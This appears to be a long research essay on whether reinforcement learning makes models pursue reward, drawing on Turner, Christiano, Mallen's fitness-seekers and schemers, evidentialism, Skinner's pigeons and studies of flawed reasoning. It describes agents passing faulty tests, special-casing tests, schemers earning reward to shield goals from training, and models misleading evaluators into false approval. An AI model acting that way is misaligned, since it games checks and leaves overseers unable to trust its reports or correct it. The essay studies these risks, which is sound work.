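Reinforcement learning theory often treats reward as the goal. The "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this hypothesis a dogma and ask whether it belongs among the field's basic assumptions. The hypothesis concerns how to describe goals, not whether a trained system represents reward and pursues it, so someone could accept it and still agree with Turner.

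Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that training should favour the pursuit of reward over time, because it searches for policies that earn more reward. If a system understands the world well, he wrote, it will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden added that, under RLHF, an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the human will rate highest.

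Suppose an agent faces 100 coding tasks. In 94 of them, the tests pass if and only if the repair is correct. In the other six, a faulty test rejects the correct repair and accepts a wrong one. An agent that aims at correct repairs can earn 94, while one that aims at passing tests can earn 100. The agent makes four attempts at each task, two with each aim. In the 94 sound tasks, all four attempts earn 1, so the policy-gradient update reinforces none of them. In the six faulty tasks, the attempts that aim at passing tests earn 1 and the others earn 0. With a baseline of 0.5, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The update therefore distinguishes between the two aims in only six tasks, and in all six it favours aiming at passing tests.

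Variety in training might also favour reward-seeking, as Turner concedes. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets can use thoughts about reward in both tasks, but thoughts about mazes in only one. He adds that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

Turner makes two main arguments against the idea that selection must produce reward-seekers. The first is that selecting for reward also selects for everything that regularly accompanies it. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects too. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who care about many other things. The second is that the theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward assume that the learner's experience covers every possibility, however remote. If the guarantee applied to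 people, they would cross the world for cocaine, because it is extremely rewarding. Real learners don't try everything, and an intelligent one can avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

Christiano replied that for limited exploration to produce an agent that cares about the task, reward would have to match task completion perfectly in practice. He called this an extremely strong condition. In the example with 100 tasks, six faulty tests are enough to violate it. Byrnes took a middle position in the same discussion and thought that an agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward, since features of the algorithm can favour one policy even when another earns slightly more. He has also distinguished a weak drive for reward, in which an agent wants more of it other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. Most people seem to have at most the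 weak kind.

Christiano's argument is most convincing when errors in the reward are common and the learner can detect them. When reward follows the task closely, training does little to favour one aim over the other, and Turner's argument is stronger. Researchers have since measured reward-seeking in language models, but both arguments concern why it might arise.

If the coding agent pursues reward, it cleared the cache because it expected the test to pass, not because it wanted to repair the program. When it reads the log, it learns that the test would have passed anyway, so next time it may skip clearing the cache and just run the test again. It has no reason to report the outage unless reporting earns reward. And when a wrong repair passes a faulty test, discovering that the repair is wrong doesn't discourage the agent.

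### Selection among motivations

Turner and Christiano could each be right about different systems. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris allow for this in their behavioural selection model, where they ask which motivations cause behaviour that leads training to keep those motivations. Mallen restates the model in *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The model centres on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In a simple version, a motivation causes actions, the actions produce a result in the task, and the result brings a reward. The reward determines how much training strengthens the motivation. The stronger the motivation, the more it influences what the AI does in deployment, when people put it to use, which in turn affects the world.

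A motivation can aim at any point in this chain. Mallen's "fitness-seekers" aim at influence in deployment or at something shortly before it, such as reward. "Schemers" aim at something after that influence, such as a long-term goal that they can pursue only if training leaves them in place. A "kludge" is a collection of motivations aimed at earlier points, perhaps working programs, tidy code and short logs, which together produce the best-rewarded behaviour. All three can produce almost exactly the behaviour that training favours most, so reward alone doesn't determine which one emerges. Mallen says this then depends on "implicit priors", other properties that make some motivations more likely to emerge than others.

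One such property is simplicity. Training may strengthen a single goal that applies everywhere more often than goals that apply only in certain tasks, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also needs to reason that it should earn reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If the agent never uses that reasoning during training, the reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Mallen thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge at all.

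Even agents that seem to want reward may want different things. In basic policy-gradient training, the strength of an action's reinforcement depends on its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

One agent might care about the total reward for a whole run, and another only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, these amounts are equal at every step, and the two agents behave alike. But if a three-step run brings rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the total is 2, while the return on the last action is only 1, because that action cannot affect the first reward.

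The model permits many motivations, but it still excludes those that regularly lead to poorly rewarded behaviour, at least if training goes on long enough. It also shows which motivations we cannot tell apart by observing good performance. Turner objects that reasoning from selection skips over how training works. Training modifies one network step by step rather than choosing the best from a range of finished minds. He would still use selection to suggest possible failures, as long as someone then checks whether training could produce them.

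For the agent that reads the server's log, the model gives no single prediction. Four motivations that earned the same reward before the discovery can lead to different behaviour after it:

| What the agent wants | Why it cleared the cache | What it does after reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | It blamed the cache for the failure | Leaves the cache alone and deals with the outage |
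| Reward | It expected the test to pass | Takes the easiest route to a pass |
| A long-term goal | It expected a pass to protect its goal from further training | Does whatever it expects to protect the goal |
| To clear caches | For its own sake | Clears caches as before |

Further training may or may not favour the agent that wants a working program. If outages sometimes last longer, that agent gains an advantage, because clearing the cache and retrying immediately will fail. If the designer penalises long runs, the agent may earn less reward because it spends extra steps investigating. If neither applies, its reward is unchanged.

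### Reward as evidence of value

In standard reinforcement learning, a single number, the reward signal, both teaches the learner and is what the learner tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx separates these two roles. In his view, which he calls evidentialism, biological reward signals only teach the learner. They provide evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to maximise. He compares this with vision, in which we estimate how far away an object is, using signals from the retina as evidence.

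In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The learner doesn't know the true parameter θ*, but after each step it receives an observation o whose probability depends on θ. Given the history h of its observations so far, Bayes' rule yields a degree of belief b(θ) = P(θ | h) in each possible parameter. The learner's estimate of value is then an average, weighted by these degrees of belief:

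V(s) = Σ b(θ) V_θ(s)

If the learner's model is well specified and its evidence is not systematically misleading, its belief concentrates on θ* and its estimate converges to the true value.

A learner can also converge without doing any Bayesian reasoning. It can use the observation o in place of the reward r in the temporal-difference update. In settings simple enough for it to store a separate value for every situation, the estimate converges if the signal is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals basic value:

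E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Random errors in the signal then cancel out over time, but a systematic error does not. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value is healthy eating but the reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose a cake has a basic value of 0.2 but its sweetness always produces a signal of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0 towards 1, as it did for the sound that came before food, and each cake moves it further from 0.2.

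Evidentialism is attractive mainly because it explains how people can revise what they want by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, before taking a bite. Evidentialism also explains why someone might refuse to press a button that produces reward signals directly, since such signals would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we learn to discount. De Font-Reaulx anticipates the objection that his view is no longer reinforcement learning, and replies that the standard theory is the special case in which the signal and the target coincide. He also denies that his view requires realism about value, because we can explain the actions of someone who tries to maximise holiness even if nothing is holy.

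In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) reach a similar view from the way people talk about themselves. People say they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it disappointing. That sounds like a corrected belief about their own values, and Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is the evidence for such beliefs.

Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The eater enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then the eater learns they are ant larvae, and disgust lowers the eater's estimate of how good they are. Another person says they are very healthy. The eater already values health, so the estimate rises without any new reward signal, to the extent that the eater believes this person. Finally, the eater reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths.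 The disgust is therefore weaker evidence about the eater's values than it first seemed, and the estimate partly recovers.

Statisticians call the last step explaining away. To use invented numbers, suppose the eater starts with a probability of 0.5 that escamoles are bad by the eater's own values. If the eater feels disgust with probability 0.9 when a food is bad and 0.3 when it is fine, then feeling disgust raises the probability that escamoles are bad to 0.75. But if the eater would feel disgust at any insect with probability 0.9, whether it was bad or fine, the disgust is no evidence either way, and the probability goes back to 0.5.

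Suppose the person who praised escamoles was wrong about their health benefits. When the eater finds out, the part of the estimate that depended on this claim should disappear, even if they don't eat escamoles again. Similarly, if the coding agent valued clearing caches only because it believed this repaired programs, reading the log should remove that value at once. This is the clearest prediction of self-correction among the accounts.

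Byrnes objects that saying people learn about their values implies that there is a fact of the matter and that their beliefs get closer to it. He agrees that desires shift as people learn and think, but doubts that they converge on a thing called "our values". In *Valence & Normativity* he points out that if he likes the moon, its coolness seems to belong to the moon itself, when in fact his brain has learned to respond favourably to the thought of the moon.

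Wentworth answered that the brain may treat values as something to learn about whether or not they exist, much as a confused person can have beliefs about the location of a dog he doesn't own. In a follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, he and Lorell say that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes the person's reward signals. They accept that human reward signals might not fit any such description. They add that a person can treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the signal, just as viewers who see half of a television picture turn blue conclude that the television has failed, not that the object on screen has changed.

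But people don't always agree about what counts as a fault. Byrnes responded that some drug users say the drug is wonderful, not that it has hijacked their reward system. He thinks what users say depends on whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, which is another motivation that reward may have shaped. Wentworth and Lorell could say that the best compact description settles who is right, but they have not shown that a single best description exists. This objection doesn't undermine their prediction about escamoles, because there is a fact about whether ant larvae are healthy. It matters more for final desires, where there may be no such fact.

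Both versions are primarily about people and other animals. A system that learns only by the standard temporal-difference update has no separate representation of value, so it cannot explain a reward away. Wentworth and Lorell would say that such a system learns without learning about anything. A language model can reason about whether a reward was misleading, but its motivations may not depend on what it concludes.

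### When an unfitting motivation can correct itself

Evidentialism allows the most self-correction, since a new fact can lower the value of an action before any new reward arrives. But the learner needs some evidence besides the misleading signal. Someone whose taste for sugar misleads them about what is healthy can learn about nutrition from a book. A learner whose only evidence was taste would become more confident in its mistake with every meal.

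On Turner's and Byrnes's accounts, a learner can correct an instrumental motivation as soon as it discovers that the means don't work. Once a desire has become final, it changes only after disappointing rewards, which may never come if the behaviour still happens to precede success. The learner may even avoid the experiences that would change the desire. Byrnes never smokes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an agent that understood its own training could protect a mistaken desire in the same way. This isn't inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires as signs of maturity.

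A learner that pursues reward itself will improve its methods when it discovers the truth, but its aim will stay the same. If it learns that it was wrong about its grader, it will change its behaviour at once. If it learns that its repairs are faulty, it will keep producing them as long as they pass. The behavioural selection model allows for learners that correct themselves and learners that don't, and both can earn full reward until they discover the truth. Training favours the self-correcting kind only if some tasks give less reward to an agent that holds on to the mistake.

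## When the learner's own belief is false

An agent can keep a false belief through any amount of training, as long as acting on it earns as much reward as acting on the truth. The simplest case is when the reward would have come anyway. A false belief can also earn reward when false alarms lose much less reward than missed dangers, or when faulty reasoning often ends in the right answer.

### Rewards that would have come anyway

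In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1948) described an experiment with eight hungry pigeons, kept at 75% of their well-fed weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

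Skinner thought the cause was obvious. If a bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, it becomes more likely to turn again, so the next feeding is more likely to catch it turning. Long gaps between feedings work against this, because the bird makes many turns that bring no food. Feeding every 15 seconds produced habits much more effectively than feeding every minute, although an established habit could survive longer gaps. After the food stopped, one bird that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 hops before the habit had mostly died out. When the timed feedings resumed, the hopping came back. Skinner let the habit die out a second time and resumed the feedings, and this time the bird began to walk around the cage instead.

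He wrote that the bird "behaves as if there were a causal relation" between its movements and the food. His explanation requires only that food came soon after the movement, not that the bird believed one caused the other.

Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, fed four pigeons regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and recorded their behaviour second by second. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings, but all four eventually came to peck as the next feeding approached, mostly at the wall that held the feeder. If chance had selected the habits, different birds should have ended up with different ones. Birds that had to peck a key to get their food showed much the same pattern over time. Staddon and Simmelhag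 concluded that pecking was a response to approaching food.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, also found that their pigeons behaved alike, but these birds did not peck. In the first experiment, four pigeons stepped from side to side along the feeder wall, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, all within the first two daily sessions. When Timberlake and Lucas put the feeder in the middle of a large chamber's floor, pigeons circled it much as they do when foraging on the ground. They concluded that regular feeding probably brings out behaviour that the species normally shows around food, though they did not rule out some contribution from accidental reward. Skinner stood by his result, saying in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of a pigeon's ritual was unpredictable.

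Skinner's pigeons are therefore weak evidence that reward can sustain a false belief. A pigeon that pecks because food is due may be right that food is coming and have no belief about what causes it to come. The coding agent that clears caches is a better candidate, because it writes that the cache is outdated. We could also ask it whether the test would pass if it waited and reran the test without clearing the cache. If it confidently predicts a failure, it probably believes that the cache is the problem.

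Coincidence can strengthen a habit under a policy-gradient update too. Suppose a test passes half the time whatever the agent does. The agent clears the cache once and the test passes, then it waits and the test fails. With a baseline of 0.5, clearing gets an advantage of +0.5 and waiting gets −0.5, so the update favours clearing. The opposite result is just as likely, so the updates cancel on average. But each update changes what the agent tries next, and in a limited run of training, chance may leave one habit dominant. If the agent then stops trying the alternative, it no longer gets the comparison that could correct the habit.

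### Cheap precautions and rare dangers

An agent can also do well by assuming the worst. Suppose that clearing a cache takes 1 minute, that leaving an outdated cache in place wastes 100 minutes, and that 5% of caches are outdated. An agent that believes every cache is outdated clears them all and loses 1 minute per task. An agent that trusts every cache loses 100 minutes on 5% of tasks, an average of 5 minutes per task. The suspicious agent loses a fifth as much time, even though it is wrong about 95% of caches and the trusting agent is wrong about only 5%.

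Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply this idea to human evolution. Their error management theory covers judgements people had to make under uncertainty, where one kind of error regularly did more harm than the other. The theory predicts that natural selection favoured biases towards the less harmful error. On this view, some biases in human thinking are useful features rather than defects.

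McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that a bias in behaviour need not come from a bias in belief. In the cache example, an agent that correctly puts the risk at 5% expects to lose 5 minutes by leaving a cache alone. It therefore clears every cache, just as the suspicious agent does. If z is the cost of the expensive error divided by the cost of the cheap one, an agent that minimises its expected losses takes the precaution whenever it thinks the probability of danger is above

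1 / (1 + z)

Leaving an outdated cache in place wastes 99 more minutes than clearing it, and clearing a good cache wastes 1 minute. So z is 99 and the threshold is 1%. Agents that put the risk at 2%, 5% or 100% all clear every cache and earn the same reward.

McKay and Efferson also give an example that involves no beliefs: a winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If lost wheat costs more than leftover chaff, the farmer runs the blower slowly. The machine then makes many errors that leave chaff in the wheat, but avoids a few costlier ones that would blow wheat away.

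When an agent starts taking more precautions, an observer who sees only its behaviour can't tell what changed. The agent may now think that the danger is more likely, or that it would do more harm. In a richer version of McKay and Efferson's model, the agent may also have become more confident that taking a needless precaution and failing to take a needed one do different amounts of harm. McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour leaves cognition "radically underdetermined". McKay and Dennett therefore set a strict condition, counting a false belief as useful only if a sensible policy of action that doesn't commit the agent to any belief can't explain its benefits.

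*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports a model and a behavioural experiment on this question. In both, when one kind of error was more serious than the other, the more serious error became rarer and the less serious one more common. In the model, a cognitive bias could distort how beliefs evolved, but beliefs often still moved in the right direction unless the bias was strong. So a difference in how serious errors are can make false beliefs harmless without making them common.

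In the cache example, reward determines what the agent does but not what it believes. Changing how long it takes to clear a cache can make agents with different beliefs act differently. If clearing takes 10 minutes, the agent that puts the risk at 5% stops doing it, because it expects to lose only 5 minutes by leaving the cache alone. The suspicious agent still clears the cache, because it would rather lose 10 minutes than 100, so it now earns less reward than the accurate agent. Theorems about what competent agents must represent depend on this kind of variation. Even then, the suspicious agent might only learn to leave caches alone when clearing them is slow, and still believe that they are outdated.

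### Right answers by wrong reasoning

*ContextRL* (2026) includes a physics question with a picture of two pairs of magnets. According to one model's response, the magnets in one pair attracted each other because a north pole faced a south pole. But in the picture, those magnets had their south poles facing each other, so they repelled. The model still chose the correct option, B, so a grader that checks only the chosen option would give the response full reward.

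How far such rewards strengthen a false line of reasoning depends on what else the model tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model approaches a certain type of problem in one of three ways. It uses sound reasoning with probability 0.2, a particular false line of reasoning with probability 0.5, and other reasoning with probability 0.3. These reach the right answer with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A right answer earns 1, so the average reward is

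0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.52

With this average as the baseline, each route's expected push is its probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and 0.52.

| Reasoning | Probability | Success rate | Difference from 0.52 | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.28 | +0.056 |
| False | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.08 | +0.040 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.096 |

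Training strengthens the false route because it beats the average, although it leads to the wrong answer 40% of the time. Now suppose, for simplicity, that each round of training adds these pushes directly to the probabilities. (Real training changes the model's parameters, usually in smaller steps.)

| Round | Sound | False | Other | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.520 |
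| 1 | 0.256 | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.556 | 0.129 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.374 | 0.550 | 0.076 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.042 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.022 | 0.689 |

The false route becomes more common until the average reward passes 0.6, the route's own success rate. It then becomes less common, and sound reasoning is just as common by the fifth round. A designer who stopped training after two rounds would see a higher average reward, but the model would use the false route more often than it did before training.

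If the model never tries sound reasoning, the false route keeps becoming more likely. It starts with a probability of 0.625 and the other reasoning with 0.375, which gives an average reward of 0.45. The average then rises towards the false route's own reward of 0.6 but never passes it, so the false route always earns at least the average.

Sound reasoning that is rare may also be missing from the attempts sampled in training. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that if a model finds a correct solution in 1% of attempts, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts will contain none. Even at 5%, about two-thirds of groups contain none. In the problems Zhou considers, only correct solutions earn reward, so these groups provide no training signal. Meanwhile, training on other problems narrows the range of solutions the model tries, and the rare solution may disappear before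 training has strengthened it. The danger is greater in the three-route example, because a group without sound reasoning can still strengthen the false route.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a more hopeful argument. Let p be the probability that the model reasons correctly, α the probability that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. In expectation, correct reasoning earns (1 − p)(α − β) more than this average, and incorrect reasoning earns p(α − β) less. With enough attempts per problem, training therefore favours correct reasoning whenever α is greater than β.

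The three-route example satisfies this theorem. Taken together, the false route and the other reasoning succeed 45% of the time, compared with 80% for sound reasoning, and their combined expected push is −0.056. But the false route still gains at the expense of the other reasoning, which succeeds even less often. The theorem guarantees that incorrect reasoning as a whole becomes less common, but a particular mistake can spread for a while.

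Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that α may not always be greater than β, since a bias from pretraining can happen to produce right answers. Sound reasoning might also succeed less often because it is longer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If sound reasoning had a success rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the false route would be the most successful of the three, and training would favour it even if the model regularly tried sound reasoning.

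### Flawed solutions in trained models

Results from real training runs differ on whether flawed reasoning fades. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on a set of mathematics problems and found that 20% to 40% of the solutions with the right answer relied on at least one logically invalid step. They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward for right answers. It solved more and more problems, but the share of its right answers that rested on flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

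Wen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose slowly but steadily on both easy and hard questions. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The simple model above allows for both results. If sound and flawed solutions reach the right answer equally often, training strengthens both in proportion, so the flawed share stays the same. If sound solutions succeed more often, the flawed share falls. But the two teams also used different models to judge the reasoning, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Ding and colleagues note that many of the judges they tested objected to trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction.

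They also found that flawed solutions can be useful early in training, when the model can rarely produce a fully correct one. When they penalised flawed solutions, as process rewards do, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better.

A flawed solution doesn't always contain a false belief. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws in correct answers from a small model trained only on final answers:

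| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Hasty generalisation | Checking a few cases of a true rule and declaring it proved | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Jumping to the right answer after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when it happens to be | 18 |
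| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

Someone who generalises hastily to a true rule has a true belief with too little support, but a model that cancels the sixes because it really believes one may cancel matching digits has a false belief. It will lose reward on other problems, since the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Training on varied problems would tend to correct this belief, whereas training only on problems where the trick happens to work would reinforce it.

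Miracle steps suggest that the model had the answer before it finished reasoning. Mang and colleagues asked the same model for only the final answers and examined its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They think the model probably remembered some answers from pretraining. If so, the invalid steps don't necessarily express a belief that led to the answer.

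Leading models of 2025 made similar errors on 32 questions that Mang and colleagues chose because every right answer they had seen from the small model was flawed. GPT-5 made such errors in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, and newer models may do better.

### When the written reasoning does no work

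A false sentence in a model's reasoning can mislead a reader without having influenced the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for such influence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting off a model's reasoning at successive points and making it answer immediately. If including more of the reasoning hardly changed the probability of the model's final answer, the added reasoning had done little to produce that answer.

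Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding only its answers. The influence of the reasoning on the answers fell in 19 tasks, and in 18 it was close to zero by the end of training. In tasks where the final reasoning had little influence and was also too vague for another model to follow, training without any reasoning worked about as well. Influence rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

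This makes it risky to infer a false belief from a false step, but it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are true. A model may rely on a false belief that it never writes down. To test the magnet case, one could correct the sentence about the poles and see whether the model changes its answer. If it doesn't, the sentence probably didn't affect the answer.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that, in models that reason about images, rewarding only the answer raised the rate of such mismatches from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140. In these cases the model probably did not base its answer on the written reasoning, so they are evidence of misleading text more than of false belief.

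Some researchers use the term "vestigial reasoning" for text that accompanied success during training but no longer helps the model. The simplest policy-gradient update tends to produce such text because it makes every word of a rewarded output more likely, including words that contributed nothing. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. When they stopped the model from writing reasoning, it made almost the same decisions.

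The hidden rule can also affect what the model writes. Suppose a model is rewarded for approving only applicants with a negative net income. If it mentions income in its reasoning, it will probably treat a high income as a good sign, approve the wrong people and lose reward. Training may therefore reinforce reasoning that doesn't mention income, even as the model learns to use income in its decisions. The reasoning would then mislead readers about why the model rejected someone, although the model might have no false belief about the applicant.

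### Right behaviour for the wrong reasons

Turner argued that training strengthens the thinking that comes before rewarded behaviour. If so, rewarding only good behaviour could still strengthen bad tendencies. In 2025, researchers whom Turner had encouraged tested this with programming tasks on which a model could cheat by special-casing. A special-cased solution recognises a particular test and returns the expected result. The researchers had the model solve the tasks under an instruction that encouraged such hacks. Then they discarded every solution that contained a hack and trained the model on the rest, with the instruction removed.

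The labels were perfect in the sense that every solution in the training set was honest. But the model often considered special-casing in its reasoning before deciding against it. After training, it hacked more often on tasks of the same kind.

The result doesn't depend on a false belief, since everything the model wrote about special-casing could have been true. It is closer to a case of bad motivation, but a narrower habit of thinking about tests could also explain the increase in hacking on the same kind of task.

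Training on a piece of reasoning makes the model more likely to write similar reasoning, which could explain the extra hacking. The training may not have strengthened the hidden process that originally produced the text, because a different process might reproduce the same words more easily. The experiment is better evidence that training strengthened the written reasoning than that it strengthened the process behind it. Either way, a designer can't tell what a model will do later from the quality of the rewarded solutions alone. Researchers have since tried the reverse procedure, known as recontextualization, as a remedy.

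### Justifications that follow the reward

In the cases so far, either a false belief came before the behaviour or the text had little to do with the behaviour. Training can also produce a tendency that then shapes the model's arguments. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, for complying with harmful requests in one setting. In others, they rewarded it for recommending the safer or the riskier of two options, or the immediate or the delayed one. They then gave the model written principles that required the opposite of what it had been rewarded for.

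As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly gave plausible justifications for ignoring them. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning that starts from a desired conclusion and looks for support. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these scores, a human scored 50 examples and was within one point of the model on 46 of them.

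In the main version of the test, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles, except in the setting with harmful requests. Asking this first may have encouraged the model to defend its initial answer. When they only told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

Only the setting with harmful requests clearly shows a bad motivation, because a preference for delayed rewards isn't bad in itself. The other settings show a trained tendency that overrides instructions. It is also unclear whether the models believed their justifications. Howe and Carroll point out that a text can accurately record a model's reasoning and still be motivated, if the reasoning started from the conclusion.

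Models argued for the kind of option, safe or risky, that they had been trained to prefer. This suggests that the preference came before the argument. If the models believed what they wrote, the motivation helped produce the false belief, whereas in the cache case the false belief produced the motivation. The coding agent might stop clearing caches once it learned that the server was at fault, but if someone refutes a model's justification for its preference, the model may keep the preference and find another justification.

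## When the evaluator's belief is false

Suppose the coding agent's repairs work 60% of the time and it can tell which ones do. A reviewer approves every honest report of a working repair, so an honest agent earns approval on 60% of its tasks. If the agent always claims success and the reviewer runs the program only one time in five, the reviewer also approves 80% of the repairs that the agent knows are broken, falsely believing that they work. The agent's approval rate rises to 92%.

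Ngo and colleagues argue that rewards like these could shape a learner's goals as well as its reports. They expect that, other things being equal, a learner is more likely to acquire a goal the more consistently it is rewarded for pursuing that goal. If supervisors often give rewards because of false beliefs, convincing them is rewarded every time, even when they are wrong and telling the truth would go unrewarded. The learner may therefore acquire the goal of being as convincing as possible.

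The argument depends on consistent errors. If a reviewer pressed the wrong button at random on 5% of tasks, no way of writing reports could take advantage of it. But if the reviewer always trusts a confident summary, the learner can discover this. Ngo and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at discovering such errors. They cite experiments in which researchers put falsely labelled examples in a prompt. Smaller models commonly ignored the false labels, while larger ones detected the pattern and produced more falsehoods.

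A learner can also mislead people without using words. In a 2017 experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball. It may only have learned a position that earned reward, and nothing suggests that it had a goal of convincing anyone. The argument therefore explains misleading behaviour better than it explains a goal of misleading.

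### What the evaluator sees and infers

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically modelled evaluators who see only part of what the learner did, a condition called partial observability. For example, someone may rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot read.

Let τ stand for a complete run, including everything the learner did and caused. Its true return G(τ) is the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only the observations O(τ), such as a log, and forms a belief about which run produced them. B(τ′ | O(τ)) is the probability that the evaluator gives to a possible run τ′. The evaluator then judges the run by its apparent return, the average return under this belief:

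G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′)

When comparing two runs, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent return G_obs instead of the true return G, apart from an added constant that does not change the best policy. The learner therefore maximises J_obs(π), the average apparent return of its policy π, rather than J(π), the average true return.

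The evaluator can err in either direction on a given run. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error E⁺ and an underestimation error E⁻:

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

If a run is worth 3 and looks as if it is worth 5, E⁺ is 2 and E⁻ is 0. Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues then compare the learner's policy π with a policy π* that is truly optimal, and define two kinds of failure:

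- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates π more than π*, and π looks better than π*. In symbols, Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*).
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates π less than π*, but π is actually worse. In symbols, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*).

Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, uses his childhood chores to illustrate deceptive inflation and overjustification in Filan's podcast interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the house looks cleaner than it is. Overjustification is taking a detour through the living room with a broom so that his parents see him working. His parents form a more accurate belief, but the cleaning takes longer and he blocks the television.

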